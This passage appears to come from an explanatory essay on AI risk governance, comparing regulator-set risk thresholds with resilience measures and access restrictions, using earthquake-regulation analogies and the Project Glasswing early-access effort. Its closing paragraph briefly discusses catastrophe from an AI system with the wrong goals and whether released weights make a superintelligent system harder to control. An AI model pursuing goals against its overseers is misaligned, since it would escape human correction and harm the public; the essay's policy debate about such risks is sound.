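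Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the limits. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly do so for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI companies largely govern themselves. Regulators could copy a limit from one of these industries, but they would have to choose which. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) considers nuclear power a poor model for AI because nuclear technology changes slowly, and recommends cybersecurity as a model because the field has experience with adversaries. Regulators could also weigh costs against benefits, as the shipping industry has done, using companies' revenue to represent the benefits. But AI companies' revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

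### Strengthening society or restricting the source

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can find the right limit in advance, and would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help securing the computers of hospitals and other poorly defended organisations. Most of these measures would be useful however AI develops.

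They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that a world that relies on a few controlled models will be badly prepared when one leaks. They note that a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials and equipment, which governments can control whether or not AI is involved.

The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees, arguing that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck, and other developers can match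 the leading models within months.

Acting at the source of induced earthquakes worked in Oklahoma, where the number of earthquakes fell by 97% in six years. Strengthening buildings has been much slower in Groningen, where more than 27,000 needed reinforcement. More than ten years after the Huizinge earthquake, only about 30% of the work was complete, and the committee did not expect the rest to be finished before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that resilience requires many organisations to work together, which the US government does badly. People who prefer resilience because restriction is hard to enforce should also consider how hard resilience is to achieve.

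However, a well is much easier to control than a model. It stays in one place, a regulator can inspect it, and nobody can copy it. Restricting a model is therefore most useful before release, and mainly for abilities that weaker models lack.

Giving defenders a model before its public release can still be valuable. Suppose the public release of a model with strong hacking skills creates a 1% chance each month of a crippling attack on hospitals until they have repaired their software, which takes a year. The total chance is about 11%. If defenders get the model six months before the public and the hospitals start repairs at once, the chance falls to about 6%. If the hospitals wait for the public release, it stays at 11%. Anthropic tried a similar approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could secure their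 software. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small agencies often lack the staff to use them.

The two approaches conflict most sharply over harms from which nobody could recover. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. But they admit that some measures they favour, such as publishing model weights to encourage competition, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can do that with research funding or reporting rules, but not with model weights, which can't be recalled once published.
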